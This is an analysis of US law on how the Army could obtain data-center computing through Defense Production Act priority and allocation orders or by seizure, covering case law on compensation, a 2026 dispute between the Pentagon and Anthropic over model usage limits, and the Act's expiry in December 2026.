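Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government place a priority order directly with the tenant (the AI company that owns the chips on the example campus), even though the Army has no contract with that company. How much computing the Army could get this way depends mainly on what the tenant already sells.

### The two powers in Title I

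Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, and modeled it on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War, according to Neenan and Nicastro's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). Four of its seven titles, including the one that let the government requisition property, ended in 1953. Title I survived, as did Title III, which lets the government pay for new production capacity, and Title VII, which contains definitions and rules for voluntary agreements between companies.

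The main section of Title I, 50 U.S.C. 4511 (*Priority in contracts and orders*), gives the President two powers. He may require that contracts he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over all others, and may require anyone he finds capable of performing these contracts, called rated orders, to accept them. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense, which lets him decide how a supply is divided even if the government is not buying any of it.

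The President can use either power without a war or declared emergency. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so although the government could require the developer to keep the campus running for an Army order, it could not make any of the roughly 100 people who work there stay.

### How the Army would place an order

The President has delegated these powers to the Commerce Department for most industrial goods and services. Commerce lets other agencies rate their own orders for approved programs, and the Pentagon routinely does so when it buys weapons and equipment. The rules, called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, are in title 15, part 700 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

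Different departments control priorities for different parts of a data center's operations. Chips and computing time would most likely fall under Commerce's rules, but the Energy Department controls priorities for all forms of energy, and the Pentagon controls priorities for water through the Army Corps of Engineers. A separate 2012 executive order governs certain communications services. The Army could therefore rate an order for computing on its own authority, but it would need the Energy Department's help if the campus's power plant ran short of gas.

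A priority order must include a rating, a symbol for the program it supports, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier has to follow the rules. "Immediately" does not count as a delivery date. An Army order for computing might be marked DO-A7, since A7 stands for defense electronic and communications equipment.

Priority orders have one of two ratings. A DO order comes before unrated orders, and a DX order comes before both. The Pentagon keeps DX for its most urgent programs.

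The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, so the Army may not know for two or three weeks whether it will get any chips. For emergency preparedness, the rules allow a deadline of 12 hours if a hazard is imminent and six if it has already occurred. Hazards include events that people cause, so an attack on the United States would probably qualify. It is less clear that a war fought entirely overseas would.

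### The duty to accept, and its limits

A company must accept every rated order unless an exception applies, and it cannot charge more or set worse terms than it does for comparable customers. A earlier promise of the capacity to ordinary customers does not justify a refusal. If the company cannot meet the requested date even by displacing those customers, it must reject the order as written and offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also reject a DO order that would interfere with rated orders it has already accepted.

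Three of the grounds for refusal matter most for a data center:

- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for a service the company does not perform.
- The company provides the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share that it sold, whichever is greater.

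A company cannot fully rely on these exceptions. They come from Commerce's rules, while the statute requires only that the President find the company capable of doing the work. The list of exceptions begins "Unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could withdraw one in a particular case. The company would then have to persuade a court that it was not capable of the work, or that the direction exceeded the Act.

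Once a company has accepted a rated order, it must reschedule other work as needed to meet the delivery date, even if that means diverting something almost ready for another customer. It must also pass the rating on to its suppliers. If the tenant accepted an Army order and needed more cooling to fill it, the tenant would place a rated order with the developer, which would then place one with a pump manufacturer.

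The customers who lose their place can do little about it. Another section of the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4557, protects a company from damages for anything that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas after military work for the Vietnam War delayed its jets, and in 1976 a federal appeals court threw out the airline's award of damages. But the Supreme Court decided in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that the section gives suppliers immunity and does not oblige the government to reimburse their losses. If the tenant's customers left permanently for a rival cloud company, the tenant would have only the price of the Army's order to offset the loss.

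The criminal penalty for willfully disobeying a priority order is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, according to SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a guide for the chipmaker's suppliers. The fine is negligible for a tenant that pays $500 million a year in rent, but prison is a more serious threat to its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, which is probably the remedy the Army would care about, because it wants the chips running.

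### Ordering 50,000 chips

Suppose the Army needs 50,000 chips, a third of the campus, for 90 days. That is 108 million chip-hours, or $216 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The order is simplest if, unlike at the example campus, the operator owns its chips and rents them by the hour to many customers, because it already sells what the Army wants. It would have to accept the order at its usual price and, if it had no idle chips, move other customers off 50,000 of them by the delivery date. Some of those customers might be defense contractors with rated orders. A new DO order could not displace those orders, so the operator would take chips from its other customers first.

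The Act gives the Army's order priority, but the $216 million still has to come from an appropriation. If the operator normally rents this many chips only on one-year contracts, it could insist on the same terms, which would raise the bill to about $876 million. The Army would also get the ordinary commercial service, so an operator that has never run classified work could reasonably reply that it does not offer secure computing.

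On the example campus, the developer sells only buildings, power and cooling, so it could refuse an order for cloud service. The Army could try ordering 100 megawatts of powered space instead, enough for 50,000 chips. But the tenant's racks already fill the halls, so the developer would have to remove a third of them, and the Army would get empty halls, much as it would by revoking the lease.

The tenant is the better target, and the result depends on its business:

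| What the tenant has done with its chips in the past two years | What the Army could get with a rated order |
| --- | --- |
| Rented all of them out as a cloud service | The 50,000 chips |
| Rented out 20% and trained its own models on the rest | 30,000 chips |
| Sold access to its models, but no time on the chips themselves | More access to the models |
| Used all of them for its own research | Nothing, unless Commerce withdraws the exception |

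The figure in the second row could be higher if the campus has grown. If the tenant rented out 20,000 chips when it had only 50,000, that was 40% of its capacity. The same share of today's 150,000 chips is 60,000, enough to fill the whole Army order. The rule was presumably written for factories, and a company could argue about how to measure a data center's output. Still, a tenant that never sells computing has a strong defense against a rated order, and selling a little spare computing time weakens that defense for two years.

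The Army may need only access to a model. If it wanted to use the tenant's model to analyze reports or write software, the order in the third row would work well, and the tenant would choose which chips to use. That order would not help the Army run its own simulations or train a model on its own data, unless the tenant also offered those services to other customers.

### Allocations

If a rated order fails because the company does not sell the service, an allocation might succeed. The Act has authorized allocations since 1950, but Commerce's current procedures for them date from *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system within Commerce.

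Those procedures provide for three kinds of allocation order. With a set-aside, Commerce requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it, and can divert materials, services or facilities from one purpose to another. An allotment limits how much of a material, service or facility anyone may use for a given purpose.

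All three could work on the example campus. Commerce could order the tenant to keep 15,000 chips free for the Army during a crisis, in effect imposing a surge clause without negotiation. It could direct the tenant to move 50,000 chips from training its next model to defense work. Or it could limit the number of chips the tenant uses for a purpose such as generating video. That limit would free capacity but would not give any of it to the Army.

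The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires a company to accept and comply with every allocation order it receives, except as the section specifies. A company that had never sold computing would find it harder to refuse a directive than a rated order.

The Army could not count on an allocation directive. Commerce would have to issue it, and under its rules, allocation is a fallback for when rated orders are not enough. The government also has little recent practice with allocations, whereas its contracting officers rate orders routinely. And the closer a directive came to running the tenant's chips for the Army, the more it would resemble a seizure, which the government would have to pay for.

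The statute also bars the government from using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the President finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The President must also find that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the material's normal distribution badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

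The statute's text requires these findings only for controlling general distribution, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as a condition for any use of Title I. According to the notes printed with the statute, this is because Congress in 1953 kept the full powers for defense production but largely ended them for the civilian market, except in real shortages. An Army order for 50,000 chips for its own use would not need the findings, but a national scheme to ration AI chips among hospitals, banks and AI companies almost certainly would.

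The closest recent precedent is from March 2020, when President Trump found that protective equipment and ventilators met both conditions. He then let the Department of Health and Human Services control their distribution, including in the civilian market. A similar finding for chips would be easy to write during a wartime shortage. It is less certain whether the finding could cover cloud services, because Congress added "services" to the allocation power in 1991 but the civilian-market provision still refers only to "material". The government could argue that computing time is a service that goes with the chips. The Act's definition of materials gives this argument some support because it includes services ancillary to their use.

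### Whether the Act covers cloud computing

In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a paper for Vanderbilt University's policy program, Dodge (2024) makes the fullest case that it does. Dodge wants the government to build its own cloud, partly to reduce its dependence on a few large companies, and argues that the President could start without new legislation.

In 2003 Congress extended the Act's definition of "national defense" to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, which it defined to include "cyber-based" systems. The Senate committee behind the change relied partly on a 1997 commission that had counted computing equipment, software and processes as critical. The government has since listed information technology, including cloud computing, among its 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Dodge concludes from these definitions that AI chips qualify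 as an industrial resource the government can buy under Title III. Under Title I, it could require chipmakers to prioritize its orders, much as President Biden prioritized orders for infant formula ingredients in 2022.

This helps the Army less than the paper's title suggests. Dodge proposes ordering chips from manufacturers, rather than ordering time on chips that already work in someone else's building. At the $30,000 per chip that Dodge cites, 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion, and the Army would still need somewhere to put them. The fund Dodge would use may carry over only $750 million, enough for 25,000 chips.

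The Army's legal position is stronger than Dodge's, though. The case for a civilian research cloud depends on the argument about critical infrastructure, while the Army can rely on the older core of the definition, which covers military programs and directly related activities. Title I also expressly covers services. A court would have to read the Act quite narrowly to exclude an order for computing that the Army needed in a war.

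In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argues for narrower limits on the use of the Act. Mehra criticizes President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which used the Act to make developers report on their models and safety tests. According to Mehra, the Act exists to secure supplies that the country needs for its defense, and presidents had mostly used it for tangible shortages. In Mehra's view, collecting information about AI's possible harms had little to do with that purpose, and AI was "not in short supply".

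Mehra proposes three requirements for using the Act on AI: a concrete link to national defense capabilities, a specific and identifiable threat, and a measure tied to tangible defense needs. The first comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Clinton issued under a procurement law. The judges wanted a clear connection between the order and the law's purpose, even though that law, like the Act, gave the President wide discretion. Mehra adds that courts might demand clearer permission from Congress for a measure of great economic or political significance.

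The wartime order for 50,000 chips meets all three requirements. It supplies a service the Army will use against an enemy it can name, and computing would presumably be scarce, since otherwise the Army would rent it. Mehra also accepts that courts defer to the President on national security, and would let him fund autonomous weapons under the Act. The two papers disagree much more about a peacetime order, such as one reserving a third of the campus in case AI became important in a future conflict. Mehra does not consider a general worry about technological competition enough, while Dodge would accept a declaration that chips are essential and private clouds are vulnerable to cyberattack.

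Mehra has the stronger argument about reporting rules, which were only weakly connected to supply. But the brief hardly limits what the Army could demand in a war, because the statute lets the President decide what defense requires, and judges are least willing to second-guess that decision during a war.

### Ordering a model without its limits

AI companies usually train their models to refuse some requests and sell them under usage policies that forbid certain applications. An army might want both restrictions removed.

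The usage policy is the easier of the two to remove, but the company has a fair argument for keeping it. The rules let a company refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and a policy that every customer accepts looks like one of those terms. The argument weakens if the company has relaxed the policy for someone else, because the rules bar it from giving a rated order worse terms than comparable customers get. The government could answer that "terms of sale" covers such things as price, delivery and credit, not how the Army uses what it buys, and the rules do not settle the question.

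Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove through a priority order. The company would have to retrain the model or build a different version, and it could claim the exception for services it does not perform. The Army could reply that the company is capable of the work, which is all the statute requires, and Commerce could withdraw the exception. But a rating usually changes who gets an existing product first, and an order to create a new product goes beyond that. The priority power also does not cover employment contracts, so engineers who objected could resign.

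A dispute in February 2026 came close to testing these points. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was supplying the Pentagon, but its terms prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to agree, the Associated Press reported.

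Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to remove the two limits in a statement on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to drop the company, label it a supply chain risk and use the Defense Production Act to force the limits' removal. Amodei argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. He also called the last two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use and noted that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. The department objected to a supplier dictating terms for military operations.

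The government then chose to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, but under laws other than the Defense Production Act. Because the government never issued a rated order, no judge had to decide whether a usage policy is a term of sale or whether the government can use the Act to make a company retrain a model.

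Anthropic did not give way under the threat of the Act, though the threat came with others and its separate effect is hard to judge. The episode is less informative about compute, because the Pentagon already had access to Claude and neither side was arguing about a shortage of chips. An order for 50,000 of the tenant's chips, on the tenant's usual terms, would avoid nearly all of these difficulties if the Army had its own model to run on them.

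President Trump has since cited the Act again, this time as a way to rein in dangerous AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports his view that the Act and existing national security laws already let the government do this. Experts warned that nobody had tested such tools on the most advanced models. Restraining a company's AI would call for an allocation directive, since a rated order can only make the company supply something.

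### An expiry date of December 11, 2026

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress had renewed it 53 times by 2023. Recent renewals have been short. A long extension ran out on September 30, 2025, and the powers lapsed until November, when Congress extended them to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The report's February 2026 update records a further extension, to September 30, in the annual defense bill.

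The latest extension of the Act, part of a stopgap budget law, moves its expiry to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law was signed in early September and that the stopgap funding also ends on December 11. Unless Congress acts again, the power to place a rated order for computing ends on that date.

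A longer renewal has support in the House. The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would extend the powers to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. In June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed using the defense bill to extend the powers to the same date without other changes, and the House Rules Committee (2026) also received an amendment that would add H.R. 7688 itself to the defense bill.

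H.R. 7688 would narrow Title I by letting the President use the priority power only to address a national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. The change responds to a complaint in Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, that a law for mobilizing industry in wartime has become a general tool of presidential economic policy. The new condition would hardly slow the Army in a war, because the President can declare an emergency in a day. It would matter more in a dispute like the one with Anthropic, where the government would first have to identify an emergency that its order addressed.

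If the Act lapses, four sections remain in force, but none of them lets the Army order anything. The four include the protection from damages, the rules on voluntary agreements and the government's power to review foreign investment.

The President would also keep an energy power in Title I, which a 1975 law preserves even if the rest of the Act expires. To maximize domestic energy supplies, it lets him set priorities for equipment and services that he finds scarce, critical and essential. He could use it to get a turbine to a power plant sooner, including one that serves a data center, but not to obtain computing.

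The presidential findings of April 2026 on energy are similarly indirect. One declared that capacity to process, store and transmit natural gas was essential to national defense, which allowed government financing under Title III. A campus with its own gas plant might benefit from a new pipeline, but the finding gives the government no claim on the campus's power or chips.

The military's one other source of priority orders is Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the President order "any articles or materials" for the exclusive use of the armed forces, according to an older copy of the Commerce rules on OMB.report. The government has used substitutes for the Defense Production Act before. The Act lapsed in October 1990, and Congress did not restore it until the following August, so it was not in force during the Gulf War. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush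 issued an executive order that reproduced some of the Act's provisions under other laws. Congress later backdated the renewal to the day the Act had expired.

That substitute worked for a war that needed goods such as parts and ammunition. It would be much less useful on the example campus, because section 18 covers articles and materials but does not mention services. During a lapse, the Army could order 50,000 new chips from a manufacturer and wait for delivery, but it would have a weak basis for ordering 90 days of time on the tenant's chips.

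## Seizing a data center and paying for it

If the tenant refuses a priority order, or sells nothing the Army can order, the government might requisition the chips. In a requisition, the government takes property, or the use of it for a time, without the owner's consent and pays for it. The government then decides what runs on the chips and the tenant has a claim for money, whereas under a priority order the tenant keeps running its own business but serves the Army first.

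The President needs a law that allows the government to seize a data center. The law best suited to this expired in 1953, and most of those still in force date from wars that relied on steel and ships.

### The steel mills and the lapsed title

The expired law was Title II of the 1950 Defense Production Act. It covered movable property such as equipment, so it would have applied to the tenant's racks of chips with little dispute. Congress let it lapse and formally repealed it in 2009, according to Neenan and Nicastro.

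In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled on a seizure that no statute authorized, and it left Title II of the Defense Production Act intact. Some accounts, including Cecire (2025), *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization*, wrongly say that the Court struck down the Act's property seizure provisions.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The Secretary told the company presidents to stay on and run the mills for the government. The companies sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

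Justice Black's opinion for the Court held that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave him the power to make this seizure. Two statutes, including Title II, allowed the President to take property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It had described Title II's procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Black also rejected the argument that the commander in chief can take over private plants to keep production going. He wrote that the President needed authorization from Congress for such seizures.

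Justice Jackson's concurring opinion has had more influence on later cases. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- With Congress's express or implied authorization, the President's power is at its greatest, and a challenger has a heavy burden.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the result is uncertain and may depend on events.
- Against Congress's express or implied will, the President's power is at its lowest.

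Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already provided other procedures. To supply its own needs, the government could seize a plant that failed to comply with a mandatory order, or it could condemn property through the courts. An Army that wants chips for its own work would also be supplying the government's needs. If the President sent soldiers to the example campus without using either procedure, the seizure would probably fall in the last category too.

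An attack on the United States might change the answer. Justice Burton, who voted against Truman, noted that the case did not involve an imminent invasion or a nation mobilized for total war. Justice Clark thought the President had extensive emergency powers where Congress had set no procedure. Delay in the courts also favors the government. A district judge blocked the steel seizure on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day, and the Supreme Court did not rule until June 2, 55 days after Truman acted. A 90-day seizure of chips could be more than half over before a final judgment.

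### The seizure laws that remain

Several statutes still let the government take over private facilities. Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, they do not expire in December 2026.

| Law | When the government can use it | What it can take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | In war or when war is imminent, after a company refuses a mandatory order | A plant that makes arms or "necessary supplies", or could readily be converted to do so |
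| Section 18 of the Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. 3816) | At any time, after a company refuses or fails to fill an order for the armed forces | Any "plant, mine, or other facility" of that company |
| 50 U.S.C. 82 | In time of war, without a prior order | A factory, including a building used for "any process" |
| 47 U.S.C. 606 | After the President proclaims a state or threat of war | Facilities for wire communication |
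| Ordinary condemnation | At any time, through a court, for a purpose Congress has authorized | Mainly land and buildings, or their temporary use |
| Emergency economic powers | After the President declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Control of property in which foreigners have an interest; ownership only in narrower cases |

Congress last declared war in 1942. The statutes in the table do not specify whether "war" requires a declaration, so the owner could dispute whether the government may use them in an undeclared conflict.

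**Plants that make military supplies.** Before seizing a plant under section 4882, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* provision, the President must order, through the head of any department, "necessary products or materials" of a type the company usually produces or can produce. If the company refuses to prioritize the order, fill it or sell at a reasonable price, the President can take immediate possession of the plant. Refusing a Defense Production Act order would not be enough, because section 4882 refers to orders placed under its own terms. The provision was section 2538 until a January 2021 law renumbered it.

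Its language is about manufacturing, and a data center doesn't manufacture anything in the usual sense. The best precedent for a broader reading is a case from Niagara Falls. In December 1917 the Secretary of War requisitioned all the electricity a power company could generate from its canal. To increase the output, he also cut off the water a paper mill drew from the same canal. The mill's owner sued for compensation, and the government replied that Congress had never authorized the Secretary's action.

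In *International Paper Company v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court quickly dismissed the government's defense that the requisition was unauthorized. Justice Holmes wrote that the Secretary of War had requisitioned what he needed in wartime and got it, and that the government raised its doubt only when the time came to pay. He accepted a section of the National Defense Act of 1916 as sufficient authority. Notes in Title 50 of the U.S. Code link that section to today's section 4882.

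Electricity is a close analogy to computing because machines produce both continuously, customers receive both over a line, and unused capacity is lost. But the precedent is weak, because the government was denying its own authority to avoid paying and the Court addressed the question in one paragraph. A tenant that sued before surrendering its chips would probably get a closer reading of the statute. The 1917 order also took the power company's output but left the company in charge of its plant, so the precedent does not establish that the government could occupy a data center.

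Section 18, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Utilization of industry*, allows seizure without a war or emergency. The President must find that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security, and Congress must have authorized the purchase, which can be for the Atomic Energy Commission (now the Energy Department) as well as the armed forces. Section 4882 covers only refusal, but Section 18 applies when a company "refuses or fails" to deliver, so the government could also seize the plant of a company that tried but missed the deadline.

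A data center could well count as an "other facility". The order that must come before a seizure is the harder part, because section 18 does not mention services. The Army might do better to order a finished trained model or piece of software, which the tenant can at least deliver, than to order time on the chips.

The section is also slow for large orders. The President must notify the armed services committees of any order above $25 million and then wait through 60 days of congressional session, during which either chamber can pass a resolution of disapproval. The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* makes a one-chamber veto constitutionally doubtful, but it probably doesn't invalidate the notice and waiting requirements. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost of using the whole campus would reach $25 million in about three and a half days.

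A dispute from the Second World War shows how courts might test such words. The government seized properties of the retailer Montgomery Ward after its chairman, Sewell Avery, defied the National War Labor Board. The wartime law covered a plant, mine or facility equipped for production, and the company argued that this did not include its business, according to Lawfare. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the Seventh Circuit sided with the government, but the Supreme Court set that judgment aside once the government had returned the property, leaving no binding answer. A data center fits the word "production" better than a shop does, because it at least makes something new out of electricity and data.

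50 U.S.C. 82, a less familiar law on ships and war material, has the broadest wording. In wartime, it lets the President "requisition and take over for use or operation" any factory or part of one, without first placing an order or waiting for a refusal, and whether or not the government has a contract with the owner. FindLaw's copy of the statute defines a factory to include a building used for manufacture, assembly, construction "or any process".

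Data processing is a process, and the power to seize part of a factory would suit an Army that wanted only 50,000 chips. But a court might limit "any process" to industrial processes, because the words around it include "engine works" and "dockyard". The rest of the section concerns ships, aircraft and war material. The government's case would be stronger if the chips were used to design drones or test their software, because war material includes everything required in connection with its production.

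**Communications.** Section 606 comes from the Communications Act of 1934. The congressional report *Powers of President* explains that Congress extended it in January 1942 to give the President much the same power over wires as he already had over radio. After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the President can have any department use or control facilities for wire communication, or can close them. This power ends six months after the war or threat does, or earlier if Congress so resolves. The director of the White House science office can exercise much of the President's power under section 606 once the President has made the necessary proclamations and findings, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 47*.

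JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes section 606 as applying in wartime or a national emergency. But an emergency alone is enough only for some of its powers, including those over radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, and not for those over wires. Computer chips emit some radiation, but the power to close or take over devices covers only those that could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles, which server racks can't do.

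On the example campus, section 606 clearly covers the telecom carriers' fiber lines and might cover switches that carry traffic to the outside. It would cover the chips only if training an AI model counted as communication because the data arrives by cable, and by that reasoning the law would cover nearly every modern office. The President could use section 606 to cut the campus off from its customers, but could not readily use it to make the chips run computations for the Army.

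**Ordinary condemnation.** The government can also go to court and take property by eminent domain, its power to acquire property for public use. Justice Douglas wrote in *Youngstown* that it can do this for any public purpose if Congress has authorized the taking. It can take temporary use as well as ownership, and it can sometimes do so very quickly. In 1942 the Army took possession of a laundry in Omaha the day after the government filed its petition.

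That petition relied on the Second War Powers Act, which had expanded the military's condemnation power. The general laws that remain mostly cover land and interests in land. They would probably reach the developer's buildings, cooling plant and gas plant, but the tenant can remove its server racks, so a court might well treat the racks as movable property that these laws don't cover.

**Foreign-owned property.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then freeze or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. He can confiscate such property only if the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners he finds to have planned, aided or joined in the hostilities or attack. If an investment fund from a friendly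 country owned the chips on the campus, the President could restrict what it did with them but not confiscate them. If all the owners were American, the Act would be almost useless for a seizure.

In a declared war, 50 U.S.C. 82 and section 4882 look like the best tools, and judges would probably interpret them broadly. The government is in a much weaker position in a crisis short of war, because it is unclear whether Section 18 covers computing or whether condemnation covers chips. Congress could close these gaps with a short bill if it agreed that the need was urgent.

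### How courts set the price

The main case on what the government owes for a temporary takeover involved the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, which the Army ran for soldiers from November 1942 until March 1946. The Army kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the three brothers who owned most of the company stayed on as manager. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its regular customers.

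In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a jury award of $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear. The company wanted more because its customers had gone elsewhere. The Court upheld the jury's award and sent the case back to determine whether the company was also owed something for its customer base.

The Court started with the rent that a willing owner and a willing lessee would probably have agreed on. The government's need for the property and the owner's attachment to it do not affect that amount. The government pays for the customer base only if the owner proves with solid evidence that another business would have paid for it, and then only for what the customer base would have contributed during the seizure.

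Four justices dissented, arguing that the Army had no use for the laundry's customers, had never served them and should not have to pay for them. The majority answered that compensation depends on what the owner lost. It also relied on the seizure being temporary. An owner who loses a building for good can move the business, but the laundry's money was tied up in a plant the Army might return at any time.

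Whether the government must pay for operating losses during a seizure is a separate question. In May 1943 the government seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. It had every mine fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property!" Mine officials ran the business as the government's agents. The Pewee Coal Company lost $36,128.96 during the five and a half months of government control, and the Court of Claims awarded it $2,241.26, mainly for a wage increase the government had imposed.

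The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that award five to four in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). All nine justices agreed that even a short seizure under the existing managers was a taking, but the five in the majority disagreed about who should bear the losses. Four of them thought the government, like any owner, should get the profits and bear the losses of a business it runs. Justice Reed, whose vote decided the case, would have charged the government only for losses its own actions caused.

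The government may owe nothing if it stops a business without taking it over. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered non-essential gold mines to close, to free equipment and workers for the war, but did not occupy them, according to FindLaw's summary of *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The Supreme Court denied the owners compensation in that case. The government might therefore owe a tenant nothing for forbidding it to generate video on its chips, but could owe the chips' full rent if it used them for the Army. The paper mill's victory supports this distinction, since the government had sent the mill's water to other users.

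### Ninety days of the example campus

Suppose the government takes all 150,000 chips for 90 days. That is 324 million chip-hours, or $648 million at an assumed $2 each.

The figure covers the chips and the space, cooling, power and staff needed to run them, because hourly rental prices include all of these. If the government paid the wages and gas bills itself, it would owe the companies correspondingly less rent.

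Each 50-cent change in the hourly price changes the total by $162 million, so the parties would mostly argue about the price. The government would point out that a customer who rents an entire campus gets a discount. The tenant would answer that customers pay a premium for short contracts and that chips are scarce in a war. The scarcity argument may not help the tenant much, because in *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a requisitioned tugboat, the Supreme Court excluded from compensation the part of a price rise that the government's own wartime demand had caused.

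On top of the rent, the tenant could claim for damaged equipment and perhaps for lost customers. Suppose its customer relationships normally earn it $200 million a year beyond an ordinary return on the chips. Under the approach in *Kimball*, the claim for 90 days would be about $49 million, even if some of the customers never came back. The claim would be weaker if the tenant could have served those customers from other data centers, because the laundry in *Kimball* had nowhere else to operate.

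A tenant training its own model would have a harder time recovering its main loss. A 90-day delay could let a rival release a better model first, which might cost the company far more than $648 million. But that loss depends on the company's own plans, and the government generally owes compensation only for value that could pass to another owner. The rent also covers only the chips. If the government wanted the model too, it would need authority to take that separate and possibly more valuable property.

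At the same hourly price, a seizure costs the government at least as much per chip as a priority order, and also exposes it to claims for damage and lost business that an ordinary customer would not face. The advantage of a seizure is control, because the tenant cannot refuse and has no say in what runs on the chips.

The owners might wait years for the full amount. Under section 606, the President sets the compensation and asks Congress to appropriate it. An owner who disputes the figure gets 75% at first and can sue for more. Under 50 U.S.C. 82, the first payment is only 50%, so an owner offered $648 million would receive $324 million while the case continued. The Kimball case was still unfinished in June 1949, more than six years after the Army moved in.

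### Who gets the money

Whether a company is paid depends on whether it owned something the government took. Companies that only had contracts with the owners can lose a great deal and receive nothing.

The tenant has the largest claim because it owns the chips. It also has rights in the building. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *A. W. Duckett & Co., Inc. v. United States* (1924) that a company leasing a pier was entitled to compensation for its lease when the government requisitioned the pier during the First World War.

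The developer would claim for the building, the cooling and the gas plant. Ninety days of the $500 million annual rent comes to about $123 million, which is already included in the $648 million. If the tenant's contract keeps the rent due during a seizure, the tenant would pay the developer as usual and recover the money from the government. If the contract excuses the tenant from paying, the developer would have to make its own claim.

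A separate operating company with only a service contract would be in a worse position, although the government would probably have to hire it to keep the chips running.

The tenant's customers would probably get nothing from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government took a steel company's entire output, and a buyer with a contract for some of that steel recovered nothing. Holmes distinguished that buyer from the paper mill, which held a property right in the water. Customers who have reserved computing time look much more like the steel buyer, though a customer with a lease on particular racks would have a better argument.

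The banks' loan agreements usually entitle them to compensation paid to the borrower, so their share would come out of the developer's money. A 90-day seizure would leave their security in place, but the developer could miss loan payments while it waited for the government to pay. The banks might then have to decide whether to foreclose on a data center the Army was using.

### What federal land changes

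Under the seizure statutes, the government's power to take a facility depends on what the facility does and, for the emergency economic powers, on whether foreigners have an interest in it. Owning the land does not strengthen the government's claim under any of these statutes. The President would need the same war, refused order or proclamation to seize the example campus as to seize an identical one on private land.

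Owning the land saves the government little money. The developer has paid for the right to use the 1,000 acres, so the government would have to pay for interrupting that use. At the assumed rent of $20,000 per acre a year, 90 days' use of the land is worth about $5 million, less than 1% of the $648 million. Owning the land makes a bigger practical difference, because soldiers are already nearby and the base commander may control the gate.

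A lease that the Army could revoke at any time would be worth less to the developer, which might reduce its compensation. But the government probably could not seize the campus and claim afterwards that it had only ended the lease. It argued similarly in the paper mill case that its requisition had revoked the federal license to use the water. Holmes rejected this because the Secretary of War had acted under the power to take property and had promised to pay for it.

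The Army could best use its position as landlord by settling the terms of a seizure in advance. A lease could fix the hourly price, set a date for the first payment or have the developer waive some of its own claims, but the developer could not waive its tenant's claims. At Niagara, the power company gave up all compensation in return for permission to keep selling its electricity to approved customers, and the government still had to pay the paper mill.

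## Standby contracts and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet

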